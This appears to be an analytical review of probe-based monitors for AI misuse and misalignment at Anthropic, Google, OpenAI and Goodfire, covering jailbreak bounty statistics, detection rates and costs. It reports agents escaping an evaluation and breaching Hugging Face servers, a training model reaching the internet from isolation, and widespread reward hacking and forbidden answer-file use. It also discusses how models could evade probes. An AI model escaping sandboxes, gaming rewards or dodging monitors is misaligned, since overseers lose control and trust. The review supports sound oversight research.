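Anthropic measured misses by running a bounty programme that paid people to attack each system. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and language models graded the answers against a list of key facts. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions with at least half as much detail, by this measure, as an unguarded model would give.

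Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, over an estimated 1,736 hours of work. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no single method that got the system to answer all eight questions to that standard. By comparison, 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt original had turned up 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of which worked on all eight questions.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence for a ranking. At the original system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the exchange classifier's rate, the chance of one or none is 48%. These figures assume independent attempts by equally skilled attackers, which is generous. The result is moderate evidence that the final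 system improves on the original and almost no evidence that it improves on the two in between. It is better evidence that the team cut computation more than fortyfold without an obvious loss of protection, though a modest loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

In the trials of the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants the old questions and grading lists to practise with. These changes should have made attackers more effective, so the later systems' low rates are somewhat more impressive than they look.

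Automated attacks could provide larger samples. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds ways around its classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. A method like that could test every new probe before release, with enough attempts to distinguish a rate of 0.005 per thousand from one of 0.009. About 2 million attempts on each system would usually suffice, ten times as many as the final system received.

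### Google's probes in Gemini

Google has published a great deal about the design of its probes but little about how they perform in deployment. Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, but the results they report are error rates on test sets. They do not give the share of live Gemini traffic that a probe escalates, the share the system refuses, or the compute it adds.

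Anthropic's and Google's systems are hard to compare because they differ in both design and target. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic's probe uses all layers and judges the whole exchange, while Google's uses one middle layer and judges only the prompt. Google's probe looks for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to separate from legitimate work than the requests about weapons of mass destruction that Anthropic's looks for. Known jailbreaks got past every method Google tested more than 1% of the time. A higher miss rate for Google would therefore not show that its probes are worse.

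Google's published tests don't show how much protection a check on the reply would add, but Anthropic's experience with prompts that look harmless by themselves suggests that such a check could matter.

### OpenAI's probes for its own agents

Anthropic and Google use probes to look for users who misuse a model. OpenAI also uses probes to look for misbehaviour by the model itself, mainly inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer system, from activation probes to automated investigations, with people responding to the findings. OpenAI's earlier safeguards, described in the 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, began instead with a fast classifier that recognised topics such as biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

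*OpenAI* (2026), from the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, describes the layers in more detail. OpenAI tunes the probes to miss as little as possible, accepting more false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If the case still looks serious, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a last automated layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

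OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can recognise new kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag. This takes more compute than running the probes. If the probes escalated 5.5% of traffic, the same rate as Anthropic's, the random sample would raise the reviewer's share to 10.2% and nearly double the compute it uses. OpenAI's actual escalation rate may be quite different. Like the random sampling described earlier, the sample lets the reviewer see some transcripts from agents that fool the probes.

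OpenAI expanded the system after July 2026, when agents running an internal model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running, and the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors.

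A real case in September is more convincing. A model in training used the system that looks up web addresses to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. The account doesn't separate the contribution of the probes, which run first and take little compute, from that of the layers above them.

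### Goodfire's monitors

Most companies that deploy a model did not train it and have no interpretability team. Goodfire sells monitoring to such companies. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs when three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, were given three tests of agents. The paper defines reward hacking broadly. Its examples include recognising an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests, as well as copying a solution from memory.

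Goodfire's basic method requires very little training. The team took simple synthetic examples of code, averaged the activations for the cheating examples and for the honest ones, and subtracted:

$$w = \bar x_{\text{cheating}} - \bar x_{\text{honest}}$$

To see what this direction represents, the team searched internet text for passages that scored highly. One described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing model that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the training code, which suggests that the direction represents something general about gaming a measure. But both passages only describe cheating, so the probe may also react when an agent reads or writes about it. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the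 agent's written reasoning.

In October 2026, Goodfire launched monitors on Baseten, a service that runs models for other companies. Secondary reports give two sets of figures: 93% detection with 5.5% false alarms, and 94% detection with 8.7% false alarms. Both could be correct, because they may describe one monitor at two thresholds (lowering the threshold raises both rates) or come from different test sets or different monitored models.

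The choice between them would matter a lot in deployment. Suppose 1% of a million agent runs involve the behaviour the monitor looks for. With the first pair of figures, the monitor would raise 9,300 correct alarms and 54,450 false ones. With the second, it would raise 100 more correct alarms and about 31,700 more false ones. At least 85% of the alarms would be false with either pair, so the monitor would need a second stage. If half of all runs involved the behaviour, more than 90% of the alarms would be correct with either pair.

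### The Rakuten filter

An earlier Goodfire project is one of the few reported uses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in production. In October 2025, the company published *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, about SAE probes that detect personal data for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire's staff also discussed the project on the podcast Latent Space.

Podverse's summary of the interview mentions lightweight probes with near-zero latency and safety filters that work on individual tokens. Token-level filters suit personal data because they can remove a phone number and leave the rest of the message alone. The latency claim is plausible, since Spanioli and David found that SAE probes on one layer added little delay.

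The summary also lists two practical difficulties: handling text in several languages and moving from synthetic training data to real messages, since a company may not want to train a filter on its customers' details. Both are reasons for caution about SAE features, given that the living-room feature worked far better in English than in French. Rakuten may have had good reasons to choose SAE probes for its own data, but the filter's existence doesn't overturn Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark results.

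### What it costs to read everything with a second model

Goodfire argues that using a second language model to judge every output is slow and prohibitively expensive. To illustrate the scale, it cites an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. Whether the cost is prohibitive depends on the length of the transcripts and the model used to judge them.

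If the transcripts average 2,000 tokens, they contain 962 billion tokens in total. The small guard model from the earlier example could read them all for about $96,000 at a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, which a large developer could easily afford. If the transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens and the judge cost a hypothetical $3 per million, the total would be about $144 million. Goodfire says agents' transcripts can run to millions of tokens, so the higher estimate may be closer for long tasks.

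For short chats, a probe may save only a modest amount of money, and the shorter delay may matter more. For long agent runs that need a capable judge, using a probe as a cheap first check may determine whether the operator can monitor all the traffic or only a sample.

### Why developers want to monitor activations at all

Cost is only part of the developers' case. Anthropic's interpretability team based its December 2026 priorities mostly on what can't be learned from a model's text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that more of a model's thinking is now missing from its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors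 that use activations, to catch problems as they happen in training and deployment.

If this trend continues, the comparison between probes and guard models will change. Most experiments so far have tested whether a probe can match a language model that reads the text. A probe might also detect behaviour that a guard model can't, however much compute the guard model uses, because the evidence never reaches the text. But the probe's training examples would have to include that unspoken behaviour, which is the hardest kind for people to label.

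Lindsey also mentions investigations after an incident, which often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. These investigations can use slower methods, such as full SAEs or Natural Language Autoencoders.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar shift a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on practical problems with measurable results. Probes suit that aim because an operator can test them against a simple baseline.

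Using probes in training could make them less reliable as monitors. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. In November 2026, Goodfire described also using them during training, to reward a model for solving a task in the right way. In one experiment, models with access to an answer file learned under ordinary training to open it almost every time, although their instructions forbade it. Penalising the probe's signal reportedly reduced cheating sharply, in models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. But a model penalised for activating a probe could learn to cheat without activating it. An operator who trains against one probe would be wise to keep a second out of training and check that the second still works.

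### Judging a system from its operator's figures

Outsiders can check whether the figures in these reports are consistent with each other. For example, Anthropic's relative costs agree with its escalation rates, which makes both more believable. Relative costs are also informative when operators keep their prices secret, but they don't transfer well to another operator, who may have a different guard model, shorter conversations or a smaller model to protect.

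The largest gap in these reports is information about missed cases, and some published figures reveal less about them than they seem to. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. If the first monitor flagged 95% of them and two later filters each kept 80% of those they received, reviewers would see only 61%.

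GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of artificial attacks that reach human review. This would measure the whole system without requiring anyone to disclose real conversations. The attacks would still have to resemble real ones, so it would help if people outside the company wrote some of them.

GovAI also asks for the share of model outputs that a company monitors in each type of deployment. The Hugging Face incident shows why this share matters. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running during the evaluations in which the incident began, as Diario TI reports, so even a perfect detection rate would have made no difference. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It monitors most, but not all, of this work for less capable models that it still ranks above GPT-5.5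 Thinking.
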